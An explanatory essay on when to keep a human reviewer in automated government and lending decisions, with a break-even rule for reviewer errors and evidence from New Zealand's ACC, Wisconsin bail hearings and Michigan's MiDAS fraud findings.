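# When to keep a human in automated decisions, and why people must first be told that automation is used

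## What a human in the loop is, and the three reasons for keeping one

Government agencies, employers, lenders and insurers use software to decide, or help decide, matters such as whether a claim succeeds, who gets a job interview and what a loan costs. A human in the loop is a person who can change the result of an individual case in such a process, before or after it takes effect. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that call for some kind of human oversight or involvement. Whether this safeguard does any good depends on what the person is there to do. If the person steps in only when somebody asks, it also depends on whether people know that software was used in their case.

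### Where a person can stand

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is the public body that covers injuries from accidents. For years its staff sorted and assessed claims, such as those for treating an injured back, one by one. *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes the process that ACC then introduced, which draws on 12 million claims from 2010 to 2016. It is meant to approve standard claims automatically and send complicated ones to staff for a final decision, so the human in this loop sees only selected cases.

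ACC could have involved its staff at a different point in the process. It could have given officers a score for each claim, such as an estimate of how likely the claim was to qualify, and left them to read the file and decide. It could have had software draft each acceptance or refusal for an officer to approve before the letter went out. Or it could have let software decide every claim, with staff reviewing a decision only when the claimant objected. New Zealand's Courts Matters Bill, which Gavaghan and colleagues discuss, takes this last approach to court fines. An automated system may set the payment arrangement, and the person who owes the fine can have someone review it "without undue delay".

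A manager who watches the totals is less directly involved. She may notice that refusals have doubled in one region and have the software corrected or switched off without ever handling the back claim. Writers on the subject often describe such a person as "on the loop", and say humans are "off the loop" when nobody oversees the process. In the sense used here, the manager is in the loop only if she can also change the result for the individual claimant.

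Official promises of "human oversight" tend not to distinguish between these positions. When the New Zealand government published a stock-take of its algorithms in October 2018, the philosopher John Zerilli asked whether oversight meant that officials would vet the design, monitor the system in use or assess each decision (Scoop, *Stock-take of AI in government a great start*). An agency can do all three, but only assessing each decision puts a person in the loop for a particular case.

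Definitions differ on how much the person must be able to do. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including a person who has no real chance of doing the job well. They chose this wide definition because the laws they study regularly put people in that position. A narrower definition, which counts only people who can change the result, is more useful for somebody designing a process, though people with that power may not use it.

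Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, which no longer needs a human operator to move it up and down, though the passenger is still in charge if the task includes choosing the floor. Hiring has the same ambiguity with more at stake. Suppose software screens a thousand applications and a recruiter interviews the forty that pass. The recruiter is in the loop for those forty, but no human is in the loop for the other 960 unless someone can bring a rejected application back.

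### Decision support and automated decisions

Decision support is software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. An automated decision is one that software makes, or shapes so strongly that its output usually settles the result. Job titles are a poor guide to which of the two is happening. Two benefits officers may have the same screen and the same formal authority, but one reads the file and departs from the recommendation when the file calls for it, which is called an override, while the other signs whatever appears. The second officer's decisions are automated, even though both officers have decision support on paper.

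New Zealand's public law makes a similar distinction. A minister or official who holds a statutory power must generally exercise it personally. Gavaghan and colleagues point out that an official who rubber-stamps someone else's advice may have delegated the power unlawfully while appearing to use it. They see the same danger in an official who comes to rely on an algorithm without thinking.

Canada's federal rules cover both kinds of process. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls a decision partially automated even when an officer makes the final choice, as long as the system contributed a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file. The guide leaves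 out software that applies a plain legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, because that involves no judgment. The advantage of this breadth is that a department cannot escape the directive by adding a person's signature at the end. But whether the person signing really decides can only be judged by looking at how the work is done.

### Knowing that software is used, and knowing why

Notice means telling people that automation is in use, while an explanation gives the reasons for a particular decision. A claimant whose claim for a back injury fails may want both. "We use an automated system to assess claims" is a notice, but it doesn't explain why her claim failed. She could read the explanation "We declined the claim because the injury came on gradually" without suspecting that no person had opened her file.

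In its April 2023 text, the Government of Canada's directive separately requires departments to give notice before a decision and a meaningful explanation after it, with the details depending on how serious the decision's effects are. Ministers have since revised the directive. The government's *Progress on AI in government* dates the latest amendments to 24 June 2025 and says that they increase transparency. Someone who learns of the software before the decision can send in evidence that it would otherwise lack. An explanation comes too late for that and mainly helps her decide whether to object.

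Gavaghan and colleagues distinguish a general account of how an algorithm works, available before it has decided anything, from a specific account of one decision. Telling people that an algorithm was used in their case is a third kind of information, and people easily confuse it with the other two. A department can publish a general account on its website that satisfies experts, and a claimant may still never hear that the system has handled her claim.

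### The 2019 report

The three reasons for keeping a human come from the New Zealand report that described the ACC process. Colin Gavaghan, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin, John Zerilli and Joy Liddicoat wrote it at the University of Otago, as the first phase of a project on artificial intelligence and law. The New Zealand Law Foundation funded the work. The foundation's director, Lynda Hagen, thought New Zealanders did not understand artificial intelligence and its effects well, and hoped the findings would inform better policy and regulation (University of Otago, 2019).

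The authors studied predictive models in government, a narrower subject than AI as a whole. These tools learn from past cases and then guess something unknown about a new one, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most of the examples came from criminal justice, with private firms included mainly for comparison. The authors thought regulating the large technology companies was more urgent, but they chose government because a small state can change the conduct of its own departments fairly easily. Their claims about how people behave when supervising software should also apply to a bank or an employer, since they rest on research into pilots, drivers and other operators. Their claims about statutory powers do not apply so simply to a bank, which has no such powers.

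The government's official stock-take said that a real person should exercise judgment over decisions that significantly affect people's lives. Gavaghan and colleagues, who were examining the government's systems, were more cautious. They warned that such a guarantee could be a "regulatory placebo". People tend to give a machine's output too much weight against other evidence (automation bias), so requiring a human may add only token reassurance. The researchers also said that a rule which a nominal human presence can satisfy may be worse than no rule. This is because an agency that believes it has dealt with a risk has less reason to test the software, and the public has less reason to ask questions.

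They also warned that a human can make a good system worse. They cited *R v Peta*, an appeal against an order for an offender's extended supervision. Somebody had made a mistake in a risk calculation that a computer should have done, and the Court of Appeal directed that courts should in future receive only electronically scored results from that test.

Having said all this, Gavaghan and colleagues named three circumstances in which a human in the loop is useful:

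- the automated system is not reliable enough to run on its own;
- the decision turns on factors that are not readily automatable;
- a measure of discretion is "for whatever reason desirable".

They argued that lawmakers who want a general right to human involvement should pair it with a right to know when automated decision-making is used. Unlike a duty that binds the agency in every case, a right to human involvement has no effect until someone invokes it, and people who don't know about the software cannot ask for a human. As a model for the right to know, they pointed to Articles 13 to 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which require organisations to tell people about the use of their personal data.

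The authors thought that requirements for a specific context, like the one in the Courts Matters Bill, might be more proportionate than a general right to a human, which they did not recommend. They also proposed an independent regulator because they did not expect individual rights to be enough. The people affected often lack the knowledge or the means to challenge a system, and no single claimant can see how it treats a whole population.

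The list of three is also incomplete. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human may fill, and only one, the corrective role, is about fixing the system's errors and biases. Others include protecting the affected person's dignity, being accountable for the result, and slowing a process that would otherwise run too fast. Crootof and colleagues urge regulators to specify which role they intend, because roles can conflict. A reviewer kept for accountability needs a name and a title, whereas one meant to catch mistakes needs time, evidence and the power to act on it. The three New Zealand reasons cover most of the ways a reviewer can improve a decision, and they make a workable starting point.

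### Why each reason needs its own test

Testing reliability means comparing the errors made by the software alone with those made by the software and a reviewer together, on cases where the right answer is known. The kind of error matters as well as the number, because refusing treatment to an injured person has different consequences from paying for a back injury that never happened. Gavaghan and colleagues add that software that only grants benefits also needs scrutiny, since an inaccurate system will leave out many people who need them. An agency that finds its system unreliable must still establish whether a reviewer would improve it, and *Peta* shows that a reviewer may not.

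Error rates are of little use for identifying missing facts. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Even if the formula has an excellent record, anyone who knows that the man broke his leg this morning will predict better. In *Belcher*, New Zealand's Court of Appeal made the same point about an offender's risk scores, which would have been useless to the court if an accident after his release had left him tetraplegic. One can check for missing information by listing everything that the rule makes relevant and comparing the list with what the software receives. Standards belong on the list along with facts, because a rule may depend on whether somebody acted "reasonably", which no field on the form records. But Meehl became famous chiefly for showing that simple formulas predict better than trained experts in many situations,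 and a reviewer who treats every case as an exception will lose that advantage.

Discretion is the authority to choose among lawful outcomes in the light of the individual case, and data alone cannot settle whether a human should exercise it. Even a system that predicted perfectly what officials would have done might be the wrong one to use, if Parliament gave the choice to a particular official and did not permit her to delegate it. Where the law leaves the matter open, somebody has to decide whether flexibility is worth having. Gavaghan and colleagues note that an algorithm will not make an exception for a person with a good reason, but that the freedom to make exceptions also allows prejudice and favouritism. The phrase "for whatever reason" is a rather brief treatment of that argument, and an agency that relies on discretion ought to be able to say what its reason is.

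One of these reasons can therefore apply to a process when the others do not. Suppose ACC's software misreads scanned forms. If every relevant fact is on the form and the law leaves no choice once the facts are clear, the only reason for a reviewer is that the software is unreliable, and a better scanner would remove that reason. Now suppose an agency may waive a debt in cases of hardship. Predicting more accurately who will repay would not show whether a particular debtor deserves a waiver, so there would still be a reason to keep a human however much the software improved. For a routine sprained ankle claim, handled by a system with a good record, there may be no reason to keep a human at all.

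This suggests that the agency should first test whether each reason applies to the decision, since a reviewer with no job to do adds delay and perhaps error. If a reason applies, the agency should design the review around it and give the reviewer the evidence, time and authority the job requires. It should then tell people that automation is used, early enough for them to send in a missing fact or ask for the review. This notice is the first step for the claimant, but the agency should prepare it last, because a notice that offers human review is misleading until that review is actually in place.

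## Testing whether a reviewer would correct more errors than they add

A reviewer added because software is too unreliable to run alone can overturn right outputs as well as correct wrong ones. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often she does each, and on how many of the outputs were wrong to begin with.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors and overturns a share *f* of the outputs that were right. For any given case, the chance that she removes an error is *e* × *c*, and the chance that she adds one is (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only when

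*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In an invented example, an agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Its reviewers catch half of the software's errors (*c* = 50%) and wrongly overturn 4% of its correct outputs (*f* = 4%). If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, the reviewers correct 5,000 of its 10,000 errors and add 3,600, so the total falls to 8,600. If the agency improves the software until it is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same reviewers correct 1,000 of its 2,000 errors and add 3,920, so the total rises to 4,920. Reviewers correct as many errors as they add when the software's error rate (*e*) equals *f* / (*c* + *f*), which is about 7.4% for these reviewers.

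At a 2% error rate, even reviewers who caught all 2,000 errors would make the results worse, because they would add 3,920. To break even, the agency would have to bring *f* down from 4% to about 1%. When errors are rare, almost everything the reviewer reads is correct, so even a slight tendency to overturn correct outputs adds many errors.

An agency can measure all three rates before it commits itself. It draws a random sample of past cases and has experienced officers decide the right answers without seeing the software's output. Ordinary reviewers then judge the same cases with the output attached, under their normal time limits. Good software makes few errors, so there are few to test reviewers on. A sample of 1,000 cases at a 2% error rate contains about 20 errors, and if reviewers catch ten of them, their true catch rate could be roughly 30% to 70%. The agency may have to add cases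 that it already knows the software got wrong. It should also repeat the test after a major update, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot and people tend to defer to a system that is usually right.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

The simple rule treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad, but for most benefits they are not. A reviewer who reads refusals can correct wrongful refusals and can add only wrongful grants. The reverse is true for a reviewer who reads grants.

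Suppose the invented agency's software, at its 2% error rate, refuses 10,000 claims and grants 90,000, and 1,500 of its 2,000 errors are wrongful refusals. The same reviewers would then have these effects:

| Claims reviewed | Errors by the software | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 refusals | 1,500 | 750 | 340 | 1,090 |
| 90,000 grants | 500 | 250 | 3,580 | 3,830 |
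| All 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,920 | 4,920 |

Reviewing every claim would more than double the errors, and nearly all the errors that reviewers add come from reviewing grants. If the agency has its reviewers read only refusals, they correct 750 wrongful refusals and add 340 wrongful grants. A reviewer can therefore be well worth having for some group of cases even when the average error rate is low.

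Costs fit into the same rule. Let *L* be the harm of the mistake that the reviewer may correct, *M* the harm of the mistake she may add, and *k* the cost of reading one case. Review is then worthwhile when

*e* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M* + *k*.

Suppose the agency values the harm of a wrongful refusal at $2,000 and a wrongful grant at $400, and a review costs $40. Reviewing the 10,000 refusals would prevent $1.5 million of harm, add $136,000 of harm and cost $400,000 in staff time. Reviewing the grants would cost $3.6 million in staff time, and would correct 250 wrongful grants but add 3,580 wrongful refusals. The cost of a review should also include the harm to claimants from waiting for it.

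The figures for harm are value judgments, and people will dispute them. But an agency that leaves them out also makes a value judgment, because it treats the two mistakes as equally serious.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well humans did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together.

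On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which measures differences in standard deviations so that researchers can compare tests with different scoring. By the usual convention, this is a small effect (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). However, the combination did considerably better than humans alone (+0.64).

The relevant comparison depends on what the agency would otherwise do. If officers now decide every claim unaided, the second result is a reason to give them software. If the agency could let the software decide alone, it needs to know whether a reviewer would improve the software's decisions. In the experiments, the combination beat both humans and AI working alone when the humans were better at the task (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

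Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. The people who saw the prediction therefore added four more errors per hundred reviews than they corrected. In another task, classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people who saw the AI's prediction 90%, so they corrected 17 more errors per hundred pictures than they added. The AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, so an agency can't use that rate alone to decide whether to keep a reviewer. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

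This is a reason to doubt the common assumption that a weak reviewer is better than none. But results varied greatly between experiments, and the factors the researchers examined explain only part of the variation. Participants included doctors, students and people doing small paid tasks online. The researchers also warn that laboratory set-ups may not resemble how organisations use these systems.

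Practice with feedback may matter too. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points out that people get better at judging both their own accuracy and the AI's when they learn the correct answer after each case. A claims officer who never learns how her overrides turned out lacks this feedback, which an agency could provide fairly cheaply.

Another argument for reviewers is that people may be more willing to use software if they can correct it. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in an experiment summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict other people's scores in a maths test from short profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other humans, and the researchers told them both were equally accurate on average.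 When students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised that share by 7 percentage points.

But the students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. For advice from the model, the loss was small enough to be due to chance. More worryingly, students were less likely to adjust advice that contained a large error than advice that contained a small one, and when they did adjust it, they tended to change it by less. An agency that keeps a reviewer to catch serious errors is relying on the opposite. The students were guessing test scores, so the result may not apply to trained officers who know their field. But it does show that a reviewer can make a system more acceptable without making it more accurate, so an agency should not treat staff approval as evidence that review works.

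### A trial with real judges

Bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, offer a rare test on real decisions. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then uses the scores to recommend either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return, but the judge can ignore the recommendation.

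*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that court staff in the trial calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even, which made the choice effectively random. Across 1,891 first hearings from the trial's first year, the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards.

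That leaves open whether the decisions became more accurate, which is hard to measure. If a judge sets bail, nobody can see what the person would have done if released on a promise. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Lenders and employers face it too; a lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the random assignment to get round part of the problem. The two groups of cases were alike, and the scores could affect what people did only through the judge's decision. The researchers could therefore estimate how much the scores changed the judge's error rate, but not the rate with or without them. No cases went to the tool alone, so they could only calculate a range for the difference between its error rate and the judge's.

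The scores did not improve the judge's accuracy. If the court had simply followed the tool's recommendations, it would have predicted missed court dates and new violent crime less accurately than the judge did. In particular, it would have imposed bail on more people who would have caused no trouble. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases when they saw it and in 30% when they did not.

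If we treat the tool as the system and the judge as its reviewer, the judge's overrides seem to have corrected more errors than they added. This fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, because the judge was the better decision-maker of the two. Imai and colleagues note that the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, none of which the tool used in its scores.

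These results call for caution because the trial covers one county and the analyses use interim data. The analyses also judge a decision only by what the person would have done, though other things matter in a bail decision. The recommendation depends on how much risk a county will accept, so a more lenient formula would have recommended bail for fewer harmless people.

Evidence from other courts is limited. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, but there is little evidence on when the overrides help. The review also distinguishes between whether a tool predicts reasonably well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether it improves their decisions when they use it as advice. A tool may meet one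 of these standards without meeting the next, so a vendor's accuracy figure helps an agency estimate *e* but not *c* or *f*.

### Better ways to combine the two

Newer studies suggest that whether a reviewer helps depends heavily on what the reviewer sees and when. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined debt cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A court grants a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, and only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases do. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and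 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment was granted.

The researchers built an assistant from a large language model. For each requirement, it gives a recommendation and cites the passages in the file that the recommendation is based on, so the reviewer can check them. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

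For an agency that could automate fully, the important comparison is between students using the assistant and the assistant alone. In the earlier experiments, human involvement did harm when the automated system was more accurate than unaided people. This assistant was also more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, but students using it scored one to three points higher than it did on six of them. For example, the assistant was right 89% of the time on whether the file proved the debtor's address, and students using it were right 92% of the time. The researchers did not show that this advantage was statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the reviewers did no clear harm and may have helped a little. Students sometimes followed a wrong recommendation on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

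Part of the explanation may be that checking a quoted date against a page is easier than finding the date in 55 pages of filings. The students also had advantages that court staff lack, including a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Serious defects were rare. Only six of the 204 evaluations in each group involved a case with a broken record of who had owned the debt, and students caught the defect in half of those, with or without help. An average gain in accuracy is weak evidence about such rare errors, which may matter most to the person being sued.

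Another approach is to hide the software's answer from the reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a human and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human judgments from ten existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. The procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

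We can use their formula to see why this might help. Suppose that each human is right 80% of the time and that everyone's mistakes are independent. The procedure corrects an AI error only if both humans are right, which happens in 64% of such cases. It overturns a correct AI answer only if both humans are wrong, which happens in 4% of those cases. The procedure therefore reduces errors overall if the AI is wrong more than about 5.9% of the time. If a single human's judgment replaced the AI's, *c* would be 80% but *f* would be 20%, and the AI would have to be wrong more than 20% of the time for the human to improve the results. Requiring two people to overrule the AI gives up some corrections but avoids many more mistakes.

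Mistakes are not independent, because people often get the same cases wrong as the AI. In the ten datasets, when the AI was wrong, the second human rejected its answer in only 47% of disagreements, while people who received the AI's advice kept their own correct answer in 80%. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI's correct answer contradicted a person's own, the second human sided with the AI in 71% of cases, while people who received its advice accepted the answer in only 34%.

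When the AI was wrong, the procedure was almost 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. An agency that mainly worries about rare but disastrous software errors might reasonably prefer ordinary advice, even though its average accuracy is lower. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues did not find that it always beats the AI alone, but where people given ordinary advice had been less accurate than the AI, the procedure narrowed the gap.

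### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect benefit fraud, is at the other extreme from well-tested software. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it issued tens of thousands of fraud findings with no person involved. The agency then had trained staff make fraud decisions instead.

According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), staff later reviewed 62,784 cases in which somebody had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the review reversed 85% of those findings. In the other 22,589, the computer had flagged suspected fraud and referred the case to an investigator, and the review reversed 44%.

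The 85% figure is better to use than the 93% people often quote, because it covers many more cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of findings had been wrong, and the University of Michigan (2024) repeated that figure in an explainer on the $20 million settlement with the people affected. The 93% comes from an earlier, partial review, in which 20,965 of 22,427 findings were wrong, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*.

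The comparison can't show that investigators cut the error rate from 85% to 44%. Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so the referred cases may have differed from the start, perhaps because the evidence of fraud was stronger. The review also covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out people whom investigators cleared. Those missing cases would include any errors that investigators corrected, so we cannot calculate *c* without them. We cannot calculate *f* either, because the review did not look for people whom investigators had wrongly cleared.

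A reversal is also not quite the same as an error. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the reversals made by about halfway through the agency's review of cases with staff involvement. By then the agency had reversed 47.5% of 14,454 cases. In 15% of the reversals, staff had reached the claimant and learned something new. In 72%, the original finding had relied on averaging a person's wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do, so some of the people cleared may have committed fraud. In the final review, most reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat.

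The wage averaging is the most useful detail for anyone designing a review, because it shows that reviewers cannot be expected to correct an error built into a rule they apply themselves. Suppose a woman works for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. If the agency averages her wages over all thirteen weeks, she seems to have been working while she claimed. An investigator who uses the same average will reach the same false conclusion, and the cases in the agency's breakdown all had some staff involvement.

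Even if 85% is only a rough figure, the break-even rule favours almost any reviewer at that error rate. Out of every hundred findings, a reviewer who catches half the errors would correct about 42 and could wrongly overturn at most 15. But she would leave more than 40 people per hundred with a wrongful fraud penalty. It is better to stop using a system this unreliable until somebody has fixed it.

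### Sending only the uncertain cases to a person

An agency can have people review only the cases where the software is unsure, much as ACC does with complicated claims. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe the general method, which uses two thresholds. If the software estimates the probability that a claim qualifies, the agency might grant claims that score 95% or more, refuse those below 5%, and send the rest to an officer.

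The value of a review depends on how likely the software is to be wrong. The software will be wrong about half of the claims that score 50%, so a reviewer who never errs prevents an average of one error for every two of these claims she reviews. For claims that score 98%, she prevents only one error for every 50 reviews. An agency that can do a fixed number of reviews, and only wants as many correct decisions as possible, should therefore review the claims closest to 50%. As it widens the range of scores it reviews, each additional review prevents fewer errors on average.

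Because reviewers make mistakes, the break-even rule helps to set the thresholds. For the invented agency's reviewers, reading a claim reduces errors only if the software has more than a 7.4% chance of being wrong, so the agency should decide claims automatically when they score below about 7% or above about 93%. These thresholds change if a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful grant. Leaving staff time aside, a claim that the software would refuse is then worth reading if it has more than about a 1.6% chance of qualifying, while a claim that the software would grant is worth reading only if it has more than about a 29% chance of not qualifying. These figures assume that reviewers are equally good across the whole range, which is probably too generous, since claims that are borderline for the software are often difficult for people too.

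A person does not need to read the whole case, either. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) propose that once an AI has assessed every part of a case, a human should review only the parts where human judgments vary in ways the AI fails to predict, and where that variation affects the outcome. If an AI is always too generous by the same amount, subtracting that amount fixes the error without human review. The researchers tested the idea on 3,408 papers submitted to an AI conference, splitting each assessment into ten aspects. Human judgments on three of the aspects predicted the final scores almost as well as human judgments on all ten. However, they used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews, so nobody has yet shown that the method works when officers are deciding live claims.

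All these methods share the weakness of relying on the software's own confidence to decide which claims people see. Muric and Minton assume that the scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that of all claims scored at 95%, exactly 95% qualify. Real systems can be wrong even when their confidence is high. A scanner may misread a form in the same way every time, or Parliament may change a rule after the software has learned from cases under the old one. The affected claims then get very high or very low scores, so they never reach a reviewer.

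Suppose the invented agency decides 80,000 claims automatically and the scores imply an error rate of 1%, or 800 mistakes. If the true rate is 3%, there are 2,400 mistakes, but the reviewers' workload looks the same. Published evidence often doesn't help an agency judge this risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of criminal risk tools report how well the scores are calibrated. Michigan's figures are also a warning, however cases were chosen for investigation, because the review reversed a larger share of the findings that no investigator had seen than of those an investigator had.

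### Auditing the cases nobody reviews

The remedy is to check a random sample of the claims that the software granted or refused by itself. Every week, the agency gives a new sample to officers, who decide the claims afresh without seeing the software's answer or score. Where an officer's decision differs from the software's, a senior officer settles the matter. If the software was wrong, the agency should correct the decision as well as record the error.

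The sample must be large enough to detect the error rate the agency cares about. If officers check 300 decisions and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. If they check 1,000 and find 20 mistakes, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3%. A purely random sample may contain few refusals, so the agency should sample extra refusals and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate. It should do the same for other groups where mistakes would be serious or the software has little past data.

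The agency should compare the audit results with the software's stated confidence. If claims scored at 98% or more turn out to be wrong in 6% of cases, the agency can no longer rely on the score to decide which claims people review. It should stop deciding those claims automatically, or at least send many more of them to officers, until it has found the cause. If the audit shows that a group of claims officers now read has an error rate well below break-even, the agency can take those claims out of the queue and keep checking a sample.

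Complaints and appeals cannot replace this testing, because the people who complain are not a random sample. People who wrongly receive a benefit have little reason to report it, and many who wrongly lose one never appeal. In Michigan, appeals had settled 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total. The agency's review reversed roughly 44,000 findings against people who had not appealed.

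## Finding the facts and standards a system cannot take into account

An audit can reveal that software gets some claims wrong without revealing why. The fact that should have settled a case may be missing from the data, even if the software processed every field correctly. It may be in the data but too rare for the software to have learned how much it matters. Or the law may set a standard, such as "reasonable", "credible" or "in the child's best interests", that has no agreed measure. An agency needs to know which of these obstacles it faces, because better data can supply a missing fact but won't settle what "reasonable" means.

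### Missing facts, rare facts and open standards

On ACC's claim form, people can describe the accident in their own words. Gavaghan and colleagues report that ACC used software to sort these descriptions into categories for statistics and injury prevention, but not for deciding claims. The models that decided claims used data such as the diagnosis, the claimant's age and whether she was earning. A detail that appeared only in the description would therefore not have affected the automatic decision. ACC limited the harm this could cause by not letting the system refuse claims.

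A fact missing from the system may be in another department's database, in a letter that nobody has typed in, or known only to the claimant. The agency can connect the database or have someone read the letter, but it has to ask the claimant for what only she knows.

Rare facts are harder. Suppose a system has learned from 100,000 past claims, and an unusual medical condition appears in five of them. If four of those five qualified, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so the system has learned almost nothing about the condition. The designers may also have left the condition out. The makers of one American bail tool included a characteristic only if it had a statistically significant association with the outcome in past cases. A rare fact can fail that test even if it is decisive when it occurs.

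A person can sometimes judge a rare fact better than software can because she understands causes. She doesn't need a hundred examples to know that somebody in intensive care could not have attended an interview. But if she can't say why the fact matters, she is guessing, probably from fewer cases than the software had.

With open standards, someone has to choose what to measure before the software can learn anything. In an example from Gavaghan and colleagues, a data scientist must decide what counts as being homeless, and the answer depends partly on why we think homelessness is wrong. Designers often choose something that officials already count. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home and whether somebody will call the hotline about the child again. Both are relevant to the child's interests, but a tool could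 predict both perfectly without identifying what would be best for the child.

People do not always apply open standards as carefully as they claim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on American trademark disputes, where federal courts say they weigh as many as thirteen factors to decide whether consumers would confuse two products. The courts seem to rely on only two, the similarity of the marks and the closeness of the goods. If agency officers take similar shortcuts, software could reproduce their decisions quite accurately by copying those shortcuts, without applying the full standard.

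One way to tell these obstacles apart is to have several experienced officers decide the same file separately and write down what else they would want to know. If they disagree until they get a further document, a fact was missing. If they agree on every fact but still disagree on the result, the problem is probably the standard. When the problem is a rare fact, the officers usually agree with one another, but the software gives a different answer even though the fact is in its data.

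### Broken legs in court and in custody

Meehl's example of the broken leg and the Court of Appeal's example in *Belcher*, an accident that leaves an offender tetraplegic, are persuasive because nobody doubts the facts or their effects. In *Belcher*, an offender was challenging an order that kept him under supervision after his release, and the evidence for the order included results from three risk tools. One of them, RoC*RoI, relies on facts that a person cannot change, such as his age when he first offended. The court said that an assessment must also allow for what has happened since release.

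The accident was hypothetical. Nothing comparable had happened to Mr Belcher, and his appeal failed. The Supreme Court of New Zealand refused him leave to appeal again in *Belcher v The Chief Executive of the Department of Corrections* (2007). A court must allow for new facts, but that doesn't mean most cases contain one strong enough to displace the score.

Gavaghan and colleagues describe a system in New Zealand that automatically passed information from a debt collector to a credit reporter. They report that the country's Privacy Commissioner found in 2010 that this process breached the duty to keep personal information accurate. Somebody had to add a note to the record by hand, so the law in effect required a person to supply what the automatic transfer had left out. The woman who complained could not show that the breach had harmed her.

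Police in Durham, England, faced the problem with their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which forecast whether a person they had just arrested would reoffend. People rated as moderate risk, meaning likely to reoffend but not with serious violence, could join a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution. The designers built HART from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, using 34 predictors, most of them about past offending.

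Marion Oswald and colleagues, quoted by Gavaghan and colleagues, warned that custody officers would often know something that overrode the forecast, either from local knowledge or from other police databases. If another database records a recent threat, the police could add that database to the tool. But if an officer simply knows that two families are feuding, there may be no database to add, and her colleagues can't easily check whether she is right.

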